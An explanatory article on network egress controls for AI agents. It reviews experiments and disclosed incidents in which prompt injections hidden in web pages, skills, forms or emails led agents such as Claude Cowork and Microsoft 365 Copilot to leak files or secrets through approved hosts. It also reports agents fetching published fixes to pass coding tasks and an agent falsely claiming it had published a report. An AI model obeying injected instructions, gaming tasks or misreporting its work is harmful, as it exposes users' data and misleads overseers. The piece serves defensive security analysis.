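| Account credential | Hidden by encryption | Readable, not checked | Checked |
| File content | Hidden by encryption | Readable, not checked | Readable, not checked |
| Upload to the attacker's account | Allowed | Allowed if the rules permit uploads | Refused |
| Upload to the company's account | Allowed | Allowed if the rules permit uploads | Allowed |

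The first policy has no way to tell the two uploads apart. The second can stop the leak if the assistant only needs to download files, because the company can then refuse every upload. But this assistant's job includes saving files. Its normal uploads and the attacker's use the same method, and on many services the same path, so a rule that permits one permits the other. (Some services put the account's name in the path, and there the second policy could separate them.)

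The third policy blocks requests that use the attacker's key. Anthropic adopted it after Claude Cowork leaked files through the company's own approved service. The new proxy passes requests to that service only if they carry the token Anthropic issued for the session. Anthropic put the check on the user's machine because its servers could not tell Cowork's requests apart from those of any other customer.

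A proxy that supplies the right key may still accept a wrong one. Tracekit Box attaches the user's key when it finds the placeholder, but Ghosh doesn't describe a rule against keys that the agent got from somewhere else. The placeholder protects the user's key, but it doesn't protect the user's files as a required credential does.

Requiring a credential also can't stop a leak through an approved account. In the GitHub demonstration, the agent used the user's own login, so the third policy would have allowed the leak. If the storage service can create public links, a redirected assistant could save the contract to the company's account and then create a public link to it. Combining the second and third policies would help here, because the proxy could permit uploads to the company's account but refuse requests to create links.

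### Approving a host grants its functions

Putting a hostname on an allowlist lets the agent use every function it can reach there, unless a narrower rule applies. These functions may include uploads, messages, public posts and account settings. Anthropic writes that it used to think of its allowlist as a filter on destinations and now considers it a "capability grant". This grant is much broader than Hardy's capabilities, which each covered one file.

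Common default allowlists include hosts with many such functions. Docker's *Policies* describes two starting points for its sandboxes. The Balanced policy allows AI providers, package managers, code hosts and container registries, while Locked Down allows nothing until the user adds it. The same page warns that approving GitHub approves all the content there, including what other users post. Anthropic's Claude Code documentation gives a similar warning about GitHub.

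Agents find unintended uses of allowed hosts even without an attacker. Zarov and colleagues audited coding tasks in which agents had to fix a known fault. They had removed the published fix from the local copy of the code, but in 24 of 66 sessions the agents fetched the original project or the fix from GitHub. Those sessions scored 0.58 on average, compared with 0.05 for the others. Agents could also get the answer from an approved package registry, which served later versions of the same code, so the researchers had to block those packages before allowing the rest of the registry. The rule allowed a whole host when the researchers wanted to permit only some of its uses, which is the same flaw that lets data out through an approved host.

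The problem is older than the web. Lampson (1973), in *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, considers a customer who runs someone else's program on private data and wants to be sure that the program can't pass the data to its owner. Lampson points out that a program that works badly leaves wrong results as evidence, whereas a leak usually leaves no sign. He sorts the possible leaks into three types of channel:

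- A storage channel is a place where the program can write and an outsider can later read, such as a file.
- A legitimate channel carries information that the program is supposed to send, such as the bill for its services.
- A covert channel is something that nobody intended for communication, such as the program's effect on the speed of the computer.

In these terms, an upload to the attacker's account uses a storage channel, as did the ServiceNow attack, through the attacker's own ticket. An email or a currency request is a legitimate channel. *An Application-Layer Multi-Modal Covert-Channel Reference Monitor for LLM Agent Egress* (2026) applies Lampson's problem to agents and describes covert channels as the gap between controlling destinations and controlling content. Ordinary uploads and messages also fall into that gap, and an attacker has little need for a covert channel while those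 are available.

Lampson's remedy for leaks through legitimate channels, such as a program's bill, is masking, in which the customer decides what goes into the channel. The program's owner publishes its prices, the customer works out the bill, and the program can only accept or reject the job. Even a fixed format for the bill would cut the information the program could hide in it to a few bits or tens of bits. A required account credential masks one field in the same way, because the company decides whose account receives the file, but the agent still writes the file.

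In a 1975 reply, summarised in Purdue University's lecture slides, Steven Lipner argued that storage and legitimate channels could be closed with little effect on performance, while closing covert channels would slow the system unreasonably. His optimism about legitimate channels suits bills better than agents. A purchase order with a supplier number and a price leaves little room for a secret, but a company that uses an agent to write emails needs their wording to vary, which leaves more room.

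### Routes around the check

Even a well-chosen allowlist controls only the traffic that passes through the proxy, and only if the data actually goes to the hostname the proxy checks.

A DNS lookup can itself carry data out, because it passes the requested name to servers that outsiders may run. Ghosh cites an OpenAI disclosure from September 2026 about a research agent that reached an outside chatbot this way, because the network filter didn't cover DNS. A name can also point to one address when the proxy checks it and another when the connection opens. Tracekit Box avoids this by connecting to the address it checked, and Sandlock by looking up each approved name only once, at the start. According to *Codex CLI Network Proxy* (2026), OpenAI's Codex also checks whether an approved name leads to a private address.

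A wildcard entry on an allowlist approves every hostname under a domain, including ones nobody has reviewed. If the domain belongs to a hosting service, strangers may control some of those hostnames. Sandlock therefore doesn't accept wildcards. Tracekit Box accepts them on the allowlist but requires exact hostnames for credentials.

When one site redirects a program to another, a proxy that checks each new connection will check the second site separately. It can't check the second site if the approved service fetches the page itself, because that connection starts on the service's computers. Ghosh warns that a public server for Go language packages works this way and could relay private data. Anthropic's new proxy for Claude Cowork blocks the request headers that would trigger such a fetch.

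Tool servers may also make their own connections. Lampson's rule is that any untrusted program called by a confined program must be confined too, but products often break this rule for practical reasons. Anthropic ran local MCP servers inside Cowork's virtual machine but later moved them out, because they were hard to audit there, broke when the machine was updated, and sometimes needed a database on the user's computer. It now treats them like any other software a user installs. If the stranger's currency server runs this way, it can send whatever it receives to any address, even if the proxy strictly limits the assistant's own code. If the server is remote, the company can limit only what the assistant sends to it.

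### Which agents have these controls

In theory, Podala Narasimha's architecture closes several of these gaps. It is for agents that manage computer systems on Kubernetes, software that runs containers across many machines. The agent can connect only to a name lookup service, a gateway and a single language model service. The gateway checks the tool and arguments of each call before passing it to a tool server. Tool servers come from an approved internal registry and have their own default-deny network rules, as Lampson's rule requires. Code that the agent writes runs in a separate sandbox, normally with no outside access.

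Data can still leave in two ways. The agent must send its context to the model's provider to work, which Podala Narasimha lists as a remaining risk. The sample network policy also lets the agent look up any domain name, so the DNS gap stays open unless the company's own name server filters the requests. The paper analyzes four attacks but reports no experiments, so it is better evidence of what engineers can build than of how well the design works.

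Real agents often have much less. In *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems*, Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues (2026) compared four open-source assistants that run on the user's own computer, including OpenClaw, the best known. They checked which protections from operating systems each one had, then tried 16 attacks, mostly with the recommended default settings. The table shows the two protections most relevant here and the results of the two network attacks.

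| Agent | Sandboxing | Network filtering | Fetched an arbitrary web address | Sent an unauthorised message |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenClaw | Partial | None | Yes | Yes |
| IronClaw | Partial | Partial | Yes | Yes |
| Nanobot | Partial | None | Yes | Yes |
| NemoClaw | Full | Full | No | Yes |

NemoClaw, which runs OpenClaw inside a container with a filtering gateway, was the only system to block the web address. It still sent the unauthorised message, presumably because it needs a messaging service to talk to its user. Permission to reach that service also let it write to other people on it. IronClaw has an allowlist for some of its tools but fetched the address anyway. Pirch and colleagues warn that an agent can use any channel the filter leaves out.

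Of the 16 attacks, 11 also succeeded against NemoClaw, compared with 7 each against IronClaw and Nanobot. NemoClaw's sandbox protected the host computer well, but attacks between users or between add-ons succeeded because they happened inside the sandbox. The researchers counted an attack as successful if any of three attempts worked, so the counts don't show how often an attack would work. Some attacks didn't apply to IronClaw, which has fewer features.

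### What the controls cost

Restrictions can stop an agent from doing its job. In *Permission Denied*, Davidovich, Amar and colleagues (2026) ran 12 coding agents on 89 tasks with and without typical company restrictions. The strictest setting, which combined an allowlist of 205 domains with mostly read-only files and no administrator rights, made seven tasks impossible. On the other 82, the average success rate fell from 72.5% to 65.1%.

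The allowlist probably caused only a small part of that drop. Removing administrator rights, with the network still open, had already lowered the success rate to 66.9%. The network, file and further privilege limits together caused the remaining 1.8-point drop, and the study didn't separate their effects. The allowlist by itself made only one task impossible.

Blocked connections were still the most common obstacle. They affected 500 of the 2,051 trials with complete records, and those trials averaged 10.5 blocked connections each because the agent usually kept trying. Many agents then found a substitute on an approved host or rebuilt the missing tool themselves. This raised the average cost per task under the strictest setting by 16% to 167%, depending on the agent.

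The list's breadth helps explain why so few tasks became impossible. The researchers added no domains for particular tasks, and the official solutions used 21 domains that were not on the list, but in nearly every case an approved host offered an equivalent. That breadth would also help an agent find somewhere to put a stolen file. Davidovich and colleagues measured how much the restrictions hindered the tasks, not how secure they were, and didn't test a shorter list.

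Someone also has to maintain the rules. Podala Narasimha reports that the built-in network rules on Amazon's managed Kubernetes service can't use hostnames, so customers have to install other software or a proxy. Microsoft charges extra for hostname filtering and warns of slower performance above about 1,000 requests a second for each group of containers. Google's version handles at most 50 addresses for each hostname. Rules spread over several layers can also become inconsistent, so they need their own tests. A proxy that decrypts traffic adds certificates to manage and can be the weakest part of the system. Anthropic reports that the established sandbox software in its products has been dependable, but that the proxy it wrote itself failed.

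Sandboxes also reduce how often users have to approve an agent's actions. Claude Code's users approved about 93% of its permission requests, which suggests that many had stopped reading them. After Anthropic added a sandbox in which most commands could run without approval, requests fell by 84%. Cowork's virtual machine kept the agent away from the rest of the computer, but it also kept out the security software that companies use to watch for intrusions. Administrators can export a log of what the agent did, but they can't monitor it live.

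## Controlled tests of network restrictions

Researchers have to run the same attack with and without a network restriction to find out how much it prevents. Lan, Kaul and colleagues (2026) did this in *Silent Egress* with an assistant that summarises web pages.

### A harmless summary and a hidden request

The user gave the assistant a URL and asked for a summary. The assistant fetched the page and put its title, description and text into the model's context, which also held a secret, such as an API key. The page contained an instruction to send the secret to the researchers' server. The researchers varied where on the page the instruction appeared, whether the URL led to the page directly or through redirects, and whether the secret was to be sent in one request or several. They ran each of the 16 combinations 30 times, for 480 runs in total.

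A request reached the collection server in 423 runs (88.1%). In 95% of those, the answer shown to the user looked harmless, so checking only the answer would have missed the attack. In 120 control runs with ordinary pages, the server received nothing.

Requests to the server did not always contain the secret. In 240 runs, the secret was supposed to leave in one request. Calculated from the paper's rates, a request arrived in 238 of these runs, and the first request contained sensitive data in 232. The figures for the other 240 runs are less reliable because they are inconsistent. The paper reports sensitive data in the first request in 26.3% of these runs and in at least one of the first three requests in 15.8%, but by the paper's definition the second figure can't be lower than the first.

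Lan and colleagues acknowledge that their test conditions favoured the attacker. They used Qwen2.5 7B, a small open model, with a minimal system prompt and the secret in plain view. They suggest that more capable models might be more vulnerable because they follow instructions better, but the low attack success rates of some recent models in other experiments are evidence against this as a general rule. The 88% figure is therefore a poor guide to how often current products leak, and the comparison of defences is more informative.

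### Eight defences against one attack

For this comparison, the researchers used only pages with the instruction in the body and asked for the secret in a single request. They ran each defence 30 times.

| Defence | Agent tried to send data | Request reached the attacker |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% |
| Stricter system prompt | 66.7% | 66.7% |
| Delimiters around the page | 100% | 100% |
| Stricter prompt and delimiters | 56.7% | 56.7% |
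| Domain allowlist | 100% | 0% |
| Filter for suspicious addresses | 83.3% | 0% |
| Keyword filter | 23.3% | 0% |
| Filter for random-looking text | 0% | 0% |
| All of the above | 0% | 0% |

The stricter system prompt told the model to treat web content as data and to take instructions only from the user. The delimiters, which marked the page as untrusted, made no difference on their own. Adding them to the stricter prompt reduced the number of runs with leaks from 20 to 17, too small a change to show that the combination works better.

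Rahman and Kim (2026), in *The Framing Gap*, found that small changes to a prompt can greatly affect whether a model leaks a secret. They gave GPT-4o a secret and a policy of keeping it confidential, then showed it pages that presented the leak as a routine technical step. The model leaked the secret in 31.9% of trials. When the policy listed specific things not to do with the secret and forbade sending it "in any form", the rate fell to 0% in 120 trials. With the list alone, the rate was 48.8%. A separate run with the original policy gave 40.0%, so the list alone may not have been much worse than that policy, but it clearly didn't protect the secret as well as the broader wording did.

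### What the allowlist's zero means

Lan and colleagues' allowlist contained four domains, three of them belonging to a fictional company. They chose an attacker's domain that was "unambiguously outside a reasonable allowlist". The agent tried to contact it in all 30 runs, and the filter blocked every attempt.

The model followed the injected instruction in every run, but nothing reached the attacker. Unlike the stricter prompt, the filter didn't depend on the model's judgement.

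But the zero follows from the setup. The filter compares the requested domain with the list, and the attacker's domain wasn't on it, so more runs would have given the same result unless the filter's code had a fault. Rahman and Kim say the same about the allowlist in their own experiment, whose 0% holds "by construction". Both results show that an allowlist stops data from going to an unapproved host, but neither covers data sent to an approved one. Lan and colleagues themselves warn that attackers could use compromised approved sites, or approved sites that forward visitors elsewhere.

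The filter for suspicious addresses is easier to get around, because an attacker who knew its rules could choose a less conspicuous address. The paper calls the filter "redirect detection", but the rules it lists concern numerical addresses, certain domain endings and words such as "steal" or "collect". The attack in this comparison didn't use redirects.

### Filters that read the content

The two content filters also have zeros in the last column, but the filters may not have caused them. The keyword filter looks for words such as "password" in a web address. Lan and colleagues report that it triggered in only 23.3% of runs and suggest that the model sometimes changed the form of the secret. If so, the altered secrets should have passed the filter and reached the server, but according to the paper, nothing did.

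The other filter measures entropy, which is higher when the characters in a text are less predictable, as in most keys. With this filter on, the agent never tried to send anything. Lan and colleagues suggest that the model avoids random-looking text when it is monitored. But the filter checks requests after the model has written them, and the paper doesn't explain how the model would have known about it. The filter might also have missed the secret, because it blocks only values above 4.0 bits per character and the example key in the paper has an entropy of about 3.85.

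Rahman and Kim's test of content filters is easier to interpret. Their agent's tools only recorded what the agent tried to send, and a separate check determined whether anyone could recover the secret from it. Across six forms of the secret, GPT-4o leaked it in 56.7% of trials without a filter and in 50.0% with a filter that looked for the exact text. A filter that first decoded the encodings its designers had anticipated reduced the rate to 0%. With three encodings that this filter was not designed for, GPT-4o leaked the secret in 33.3% of trials, the same rate as for those encodings without a filter.

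Splitting data across several requests also weakens any filter that inspects each request separately. An allowlist has neither weakness, because it doesn't need to recognise the data.

### A list of 205 domains

An allowlist of four domains would be too short for most coding agents. The 205-domain list that Davidovich and colleagues used is closer to what a company might allow, but their study did not test it against an attacker.

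Before each run, the researchers checked that the restrictions were in force. Probes attempted forbidden operations, tried to get around the restrictions (for instance by connecting to a numerical address), and confirmed that permitted operations still worked. If a required probe failed, the researchers discarded the sandbox and started a new one. *Arctic-SWE* (2026), which describes a system for training coding agents, has a simpler check. Each sandbox tries to reach the cloud provider's metadata services when it starts, and the run fails if any of them responds. The paper warns that a model can bypass proxy settings inside the sandbox if it can change them, so the network itself has to enforce the limit.

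Under Davidovich and colleagues' strictest policy, about a third of the trials with complete records (675 of 2,051) contained at least one blocked operation. Of the 5,800 blocked operations, 90.5% were network requests. Nobody had told the agents about the policy, and the system refused every one of these operations, so they aren't cases of an agent defying a rule or getting past a barrier. The researchers estimate that 62% of the blocked network requests were repeat attempts to reach a host that the system had already refused, but some were probably automatic retries by ordinary software.

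The agents rarely gave up early. About 59% of the additional failures under the strictest policy were runs that ran out of time, and 37% were finished solutions that were wrong. One task needed a file from a blocked website, so no agent could do it as intended. Agents still passed it in 13 trials by submitting the expected number, which they may have memorised in training.

The list was adapted from the default for the web version of Claude Code. It includes GitHub, GitLab and Bitbucket, every hostname under Amazon's main cloud domain, Google's cloud storage, and services that collect software error reports. Outsiders can open accounts with many of these. If Lan and colleagues' attacker had used an account at one of them, a filter using this list would have allowed the request.

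### What a narrower list would cost

Davidovich and colleagues' data suggest that the allowlist could be shorter. Only 36 of the 89 official solutions needed the network, and together they used 30 domains, only nine of which were on the list. The other 53 tasks could in principle run with access only to the model's provider.

The strictest policy broke many of the official solutions, though the agents didn't necessarily follow those. The researchers wrote replacements for 32 tasks to show that the tasks were still possible. At least five of the replacements fetched files from GitHub, and two got their data from Amazon's cloud storage. Blocking these hosts would close some of the most obvious routes for stolen data, but it would also break those replacements. The study doesn't show how many tasks the agents would then have failed.

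A company could instead write a separate allowlist for each task. *Who Grades the Agent?* (2026) describes a system that does this when testing coding agents. *Arctic-SWE* goes further and lets its sandboxes connect only to the training system and a controlled source of software packages. Both approaches are easier to set up for a fixed set of tasks than for an assistant whose user may ask for anything. A shorter allowlist also doesn't limit what an agent can do at the hosts it still allows, and *Who Grades the Agent?* excludes misuse of an allowed service from the threats it addresses.

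*HarnessSecurity-Bench* (Zhu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested the built-in security settings of six coding agents, including Claude Code and Codex, all running the same model, GLM-5.2. The paper defines network isolation as either refusing outbound connections by default or using an allowlist. Turning isolation on reduced the attack success rate from 57.1% to 0.8%, but the share of legitimate tasks completed fell by 24.5 percentage points. The attack success rate counts attacks that had their intended effect, which need not have been a leak.

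In Davidovich and colleagues' study, the allowlist and several other limits together lowered the score by only 1.8 points. The two studies used different tasks, models and settings, so the figures aren't directly comparable, but the difference is consistent with the breadth of the 205-domain list.

### Attacks through an approved service

Singh and Srinivasa (2026), in *Where Agent Defenses Fail*, tested the case Lan and colleagues' experiment left out. They set up two local servers to receive data, one approved and one not. Some legitimate tasks required the agent to upload a report to the approved server. In some attacks, an injected instruction led the agent to send a secret from a configuration file to that same server. The policy allowed the agent to read the file but not to send the secret anywhere.

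The researchers compared five arrangements. The first had no added controls, and the second checked the destination of each request. The third was a sandbox without network access. The fourth added a mediator outside that sandbox, which sent requests to approved destinations on the agent's behalf, much as an egress proxy does. In the fifth, the mediator also refused any request that contained a complete line from a file of secrets.

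The study included a pilot of 110 runs and a larger set of 300. An attack counted as harmful if the secret reached either server, or if the agent changed a protected file or contacted the unapproved server at all.

| Arrangement | Harmful attacks, pilot | Ordinary tasks completed, pilot | Harmful attacks, larger set | Ordinary tasks completed, larger set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No added controls | 7 of 14 | 8 of 8 | 12 of 36 | 24 of 24 |
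| Destination check | 2 of 14 | 8 of 8 | 6 of 36 | 24 of 24 |
| No network | 0 of 14 | 6 of 8 | 0 of 36 | 12 of 24 |
| No network, with mediator | 2 of 14 | 8 of 8 | 4 of 36 | 24 of 24 |
| Mediator and content check | 0 of 14 | 8 of 8 | 2 of 36 | 24 of 24 |

In the pilot without controls, the secret leaked three times through the unapproved server and twice through the approved one. The destination check stopped only the three leaks through the unapproved server. Cutting off the network stopped every leak, but every ordinary task that needed an upload also failed. The mediator allowed those uploads again, along with the two leaks through the approved server.

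Both leaks through the approved server in the pilot came from one scenario, which the researchers ran twice. They used a single model and attacks that didn't adapt to the defences. The experiment therefore can't show how often approved services leak data in practice. It does show, with the same agent and the same controls, that a destination check can work as designed and still let a secret out.

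The content check stopped the leaks in the pilot but missed two in the larger set, where the agent sent the secret value without the rest of its line. It also failed in both runs of a follow-up scenario in which the agent encoded the secret. Across all the arrangements in that follow-up, the researchers' own detector found five encoded secrets, and further decoding of the saved requests revealed three that it had missed.

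Singh and Srinivasa repeated the test with two existing products, SafeAgents, which scans an agent's tool calls, and OpenShell, a sandbox. Without network access, no secret got out, but neither did the ordinary reports. When the researchers added their own mediator, it delivered the reports and, in both encoded attacks, the secret. (They could not score 12 of the 80 runs, because the model that judged suspicious calls ran out of space for its answer.)

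They then made the mediator accept only a fixed public message, a stricter version of Lampson's idea of limiting what a legitimate channel can carry. This blocked both attacks, but it also blocked both ordinary reports, because the agent had written a line break in the wrong form. After each of the four refusals, the agent claimed it had published the report. Once the rule accepted other forms of line break, both ordinary reports got through and both attacks still failed. The rule works for a message whose content the company knows in advance, but it would be little help with a report the agent has to compose.

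Commey (2026), in *Names Are Not Objects*, found a similar limit in a stronger system. The agent can reach files, programs and the network only through a broker, a trusted program that checks what each request will actually do. Of 74 scripted attacks, 66 succeeded against a simple allowlist of tools, and 56 still succeeded after Commey added the kind of command sandbox found in current coding agents. With the broker, two attacks succeeded, and the system held another 14 for a person to review. It completed 43 of 46 ordinary operations, but only four of seven longer workflows.

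Both successful attacks sent an access key to an approved service in a form that the broker's scan for secrets didn't recognise. Commey had excluded this case from the system's guarantees, and included the two attacks to show where those guarantees end. Commey chose which attacks to test, so 2 in 74 isn't a leak rate. The attacks were also scripted rather than generated by a model, so the test shows what the broker lets through but not how often an injected instruction would make a model attempt them.

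### What a fuller test would measure

In both experiments, the approved service was a simple server that stored whatever it received. On a real service, the company and the attacker may both have accounts, as in the earlier upload example. Rahman and Kim leave for future work a related case in which a secret has to go to one host but must not go to another. Naik and colleagues' OMNI-LEAK experiment confirmed that data reached an attacker through email, a tool the agents were allowed to use, but it tested access to a database, not a network policy.

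No published test seems to have used separate accounts at one approved service yet. Researchers would need to simulate a service with one account for the company and another for an outsider, then look for the company's data in the outsider's account. They would record separately whether the agent followed the injected text, whether it sent a request and whether usable data arrived. They would also have to search for altered forms of the data, since Singh and Srinivasa's detector missed several.

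The most useful experiment would compare the three policies from the upload example. By design, only the one that requires the company's own credential should reliably tell the two accounts apart, but no experiment here measures how well it does so in practice or how much legitimate work it blocks. Each policy would need to be tested on the same attacks and the same ordinary uploads. The attacks would also have to succeed reasonably often with no policy in place, because blocking an attack that would have failed anyway doesn't show that a policy works. Testing many scenarios, several current models and attackers who adapt to each policy would reveal more than repeating a few fixed attacks.

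## Disclosed leaks through approved destinations

In a demonstration by security researchers, Anthropic's Claude Cowork uploaded a user's files to a stranger's account on Anthropic's own service, which was an approved destination. Researchers have also found ways to get data out through approved destinations in products from Salesforce, Microsoft and Vercel, using a different weakness each time.

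### Claude Cowork

The route was publicly known before Cowork existed. In 2025 Anthropic began letting code that Claude runs in its chat service make network requests. Under the default setting, "Package managers only", the code could reach a short list of domains, mostly for downloading software. The security researcher Johann Rehberger noticed that the list began with Anthropic's own API, the interface through which other programs use Claude. Rehberger explained in *Claude Pirate*, an October 2025 post on the blog Embrace The Red, that the API also stores files and that an upload goes to the account that owns the API key sent with it.

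In Rehberger's demonstration, a user asked Claude to analyse a document that contained hidden instructions and the attacker's key. Claude retrieved the user's last conversation, saved it as a file and uploaded it to the attacker's account. Each upload could be up to 30 megabytes. The attack worked on the first try, but Claude then refused further attempts for some time, apparently because a key in plain text looked suspicious. Rehberger eventually found a version that worked but did not publish it.

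Anthropic closed Rehberger's 25 October report within an hour, saying the problem was a model safety issue and therefore out of scope. Rehberger argued that it was a security vulnerability in the default network settings. On 30 October Anthropic confirmed that such reports were in scope and blamed the closure on a process error.

In January 2026, two days after Anthropic released Cowork as a research preview, the security company PromptArmor showed that the same route worked there. (A detector that Song and colleagues tested is also called PromptArmor.) In the demonstration, described in *Claude Cowork Exfiltrates Files*, the user connected Cowork to a folder of confidential property files and uploaded a document from the internet disguised as a "skill", a file of reusable instructions for Claude. The document contained a prompt injection that was practically invisible on the page.

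When the user asked Cowork to analyse the files with the skill, the agent uploaded a loan estimate to the attacker's account without asking for approval. The file contained financial figures and partial social security numbers. Willison (2026), in a post also called *Claude Cowork Exfiltrates Files*, described the attack as a creative workaround because Cowork's virtual machine blocked almost every other destination.

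The agent in this demonstration ran on Claude Haiku, a small model. Claude Opus 4.5 resists injections better, but PromptArmor also got it to send customer records the same way, this time using a malicious guide for software developers. PromptArmor doesn't report how many attempts either attack took.

*Anthropic Claude Vulnerability Exposes Cowork AI to Data Exfiltration via Prompt Injection* (Apostol, 2026) reports that Anthropic acknowledged the risk and began updating Cowork's virtual machine within days. In May, Anthropic published its own account of the leak. The egress proxy had checked the hostname, found Anthropic's API on the allowlist and let the upload through, as its rule required. Anthropic lists the leak among the risks it "missed", but it had accepted Rehberger's report of the same route in its chat service less than three months before it released Cowork.

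### What the repair leaves open

The new proxy accepts only the session's own token, so it rejects an upload that uses an attacker's key. Rehberger had suggested a similar restriction in October, under which the sandbox would communicate only with the logged-in user's account. To limit what an attacker can do with a stolen token, Cowork also keeps the user's main credentials in the computer's own keychain and gives the virtual machine a token with fewer permissions, which Anthropic can revoke separately.

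This check applies only to traffic to Anthropic's API. Rehberger had warned that other domains on the default list might allow similar leaks, and Anthropic describes no comparable check for them. According to its documentation, the default setting allowed GitHub, among other sources. A company that adds its own domains to the list has to consider what an outsider could receive through an account at each one.

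A leak that uses the right credential would still get through, as in the GitHub demonstration. Whether that is possible with Anthropic's API depends on what the session token permits, and Anthropic's description doesn't list those permissions.

The proxy runs inside the virtual machine and MCP servers run elsewhere, so some traffic never reaches it. If an agent gained full control of the machine, only two of Cowork's six main isolation mechanisms would survive, because they work from outside the machine's kernel. The proxy would presumably also fail. Vercel's firewall and Ghosh's Tracekit Box avoid this weakness by keeping their network controls on the host.

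Much of the remaining risk depends on administrators' settings. PromptArmor's *Implement Claude Cowork Securely* (2026), a guide last updated in June, recommends that the most cautious organisations turn off the sandbox's network access, plugins and connections to outside services. For those that want more functions, it suggests the "Package managers only" setting plus any domains they have approved. Rehberger exploited that setting in the chat service, so its safety in Cowork depends partly on the repaired proxy. Administrators should also test that each setting works, because PromptArmor found that a blocklist for Claude's browser extension did not seem to block anything.

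### A lapsed domain at Salesforce

An allowlist can also become unsafe without anyone editing it. In September 2025 the security company Noma Security disclosed ForcedLeak, an attack on Agentforce, Salesforce's platform for AI agents that work with companies' customer records. Salesforce's Web-to-Lead feature adds what visitors type in a company's website forms to those records. A visitor could therefore submit a prompt injection that would take effect when an agent later processed the entry.

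The injected text could make the agent put customer emails into the address of an image, according to ThaiCERT's *ForcedLeak Vulnerability in Salesforce Agentforce Risks CRM Data Exposure via Prompt Injection*. Loading the image would send those emails to the server that hosted it. Salesforce had a defence against this, a Content Security Policy, which lets the browser load a page's images and other material only from listed sites.

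One domain on Salesforce's list had expired, and the researchers registered it for $5, BeyondMachines reports. The policy then treated their server as a trusted part of Salesforce.

Noma reported the flaw on 28 July, and Salesforce acknowledged it three days later. On 8 September Salesforce began enforcing a list of trusted addresses for its agents' output. It also regained control of the expired domain, according to The Hacker News (2025). Regaining the domain mattered because a stricter check would not help if the list still contained a domain that someone else owned. An administrator approves a hostname based on who owns it that day, so someone has to check ownership again later, much as a host has to compare a tool's description with the version a user approved.

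### A relay at Microsoft

Microsoft owned the approved domain throughout the EchoLeak attack. In January 2025, the security company Aim Security discovered the attack on Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that can search a user's email and files. *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) reconstructs the attack from Aim's account.

An outsider sent an employee an email that contained hidden instructions. The employee didn't have to open it or click anything. When the employee later asked Copilot a question, Copilot retrieved the email along with internal documents, and the instructions made it put sensitive details into the address of an image in its answer. Copilot couldn't send email on its own, but the application that displayed the answer loaded the image automatically, and that request sent the details out.

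The attack got past several Microsoft defences. A classifier looked for injected prompts in incoming text, but it missed the email, which read like an ordinary business message. A filter removed outside links from Copilot's answers, but not the type of link that the attack used. A Content Security Policy blocked images from domains that weren't on an approved list, but the list included a Microsoft Teams service that fetches previews of other web pages. The browser contacted the Teams service, which contacted the attacker's server and passed on the data in the address.

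Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers in May 2025, before Aim published its findings on 11 June. According to SC Media, Microsoft said that nobody had exploited it in real attacks and that users did not need to do anything. Reddy and Gujral still call it a "real-world" exploit because it worked on a product in use.

A related weakness appeared in another Microsoft product a year later. Microsoft Copilot Cowork could send messages containing external images to the user's own inbox without approval. When the user opened such a message, the image request could carry data to an attacker. Willison (2026), in *Microsoft Copilot Cowork Exfiltrates Files*, adds that the data could include links that let anyone download the user's files. Displaying the message therefore created a second way for data to leave, even though emailing oneself looks harmless enough to allow without approval.

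### A second connection at Vercel

The cloud company Vercel offers a sandbox for running code, including code written by agents. In August 2026, Tuttle explained in *A sandbox without a network boundary is only half a sandbox* that Vercel's firewall, like Claude Code's built-in proxy, normally checks where a connection is going without decrypting it. Customers can have it decrypt traffic to particular hosts and check the details of each request. Tuttle warned that every permitted destination is part of the security boundary, and mentioned trusted package services that attackers had turned into relays.

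Later that month, Vercel (2026) offered researchers up to $50,000 for each way they found to break out of the sandbox, and up to $1 million in total. The two-week challenge included attempts to reach destinations that the customer had not approved.

About six weeks after the challenge closed, the security start-up AIR disclosed a flaw of this kind. Smalley (2026) reports in *Sandbox vulnerability gives rogue AI agents a path to escape* that code in the sandbox could make an approved server contact the attacker's server and pass information to it. The sandbox never contacted the attacker's server directly, so the firewall detected only a permitted connection. AIR's researchers studied what an agent could do once it had turned against its user, not how someone might redirect it.

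AIR found no evidence that anyone had exploited the flaw but could not rule it out. AIR's co-founder Niv Hoffman said in October that Vercel needed time because it was not yet clear how to fix the problem. By early December, there was no public report of a fix.

### Four approvals that did not cover the whole route

| | Claude Cowork | ForcedLeak | EchoLeak | Vercel Sandbox |
|---|---|---|---|---|
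| Entry point | Uploaded file | Web form | Email | None tested; AIR assumed a rogue agent |
| Approved destination | Anthropic's API | A domain that Salesforce had let expire | A Microsoft Teams service | An approved server |
| What the control saw | An approved hostname, but not whose account would receive the file | A domain on the list, but not its new owner | An approved domain, but not the server that the service would contact | An approved hostname, but not the further connection |
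| Remedy | The proxy accepts only the session's own token | Salesforce recovered the domain and enforced a list of trusted addresses | Microsoft changed its servers | No fix reported by early December 2026 |
| Evidence of real exploitation | None reported | None reported | None, according to Microsoft | None found, but not ruled out |

In all four cases, the destination was on the allowlist, unlike the attacker's domain in Lan and colleagues' test. The controls checked where a connection was going, but Lampson's confinement problem is about who can end up with the information.

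Each of these leaks needed a different remedy. Requiring the session's own credential would not have stopped ForcedLeak, because the data travelled in the address of an image and the attacker needed no account. Checking who owns each domain would not have exposed the problem in Cowork, because Anthropic owned the API. In EchoLeak, the domain and its owner were genuine, but the service had a function that could contact any address. An administrator therefore has to ask who controls each approved host now, whose accounts it serves, and whether it can be made to pass data on.

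The two browser cases also differ from the other two in where the check takes place. A Content Security Policy controls what the user's browser loads when it displays an answer. If the browser runs outside the sandbox, its requests would not pass through an egress proxy around the agent's code. A company that restricts its agent's network access still has to consider the applications that display the agent's output.

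### Anthropic's experience with approvals and isolation

Anthropic's May account also reports that users approved 93% of Claude Code's permission requests. Even careful users would approve most requests if most were harmless, so this rate alone doesn't show that users had stopped reading them. In usage data, experienced users approved actions automatically about twice as often as new users, but they also interrupted the agent more often while it was working. They seem to have replaced checks on each step with more general supervision, which only works if they notice when the agent goes wrong.

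Permission requests fell 84% after Anthropic added a sandbox. The drop is good evidence that a sandbox makes an agent less tiresome to use, but it doesn't measure how many attacks the sandbox stops. Anthropic doesn't report whether users read the remaining requests more carefully.

Some Claude Code users now let a classifier decide instead, using auto mode. The classifier blocks about 0.4% of harmless commands and misses about 17% of actions where the agent goes further than it should. Anthropic recommends using auto mode inside a sandbox rather than as a replacement for one.

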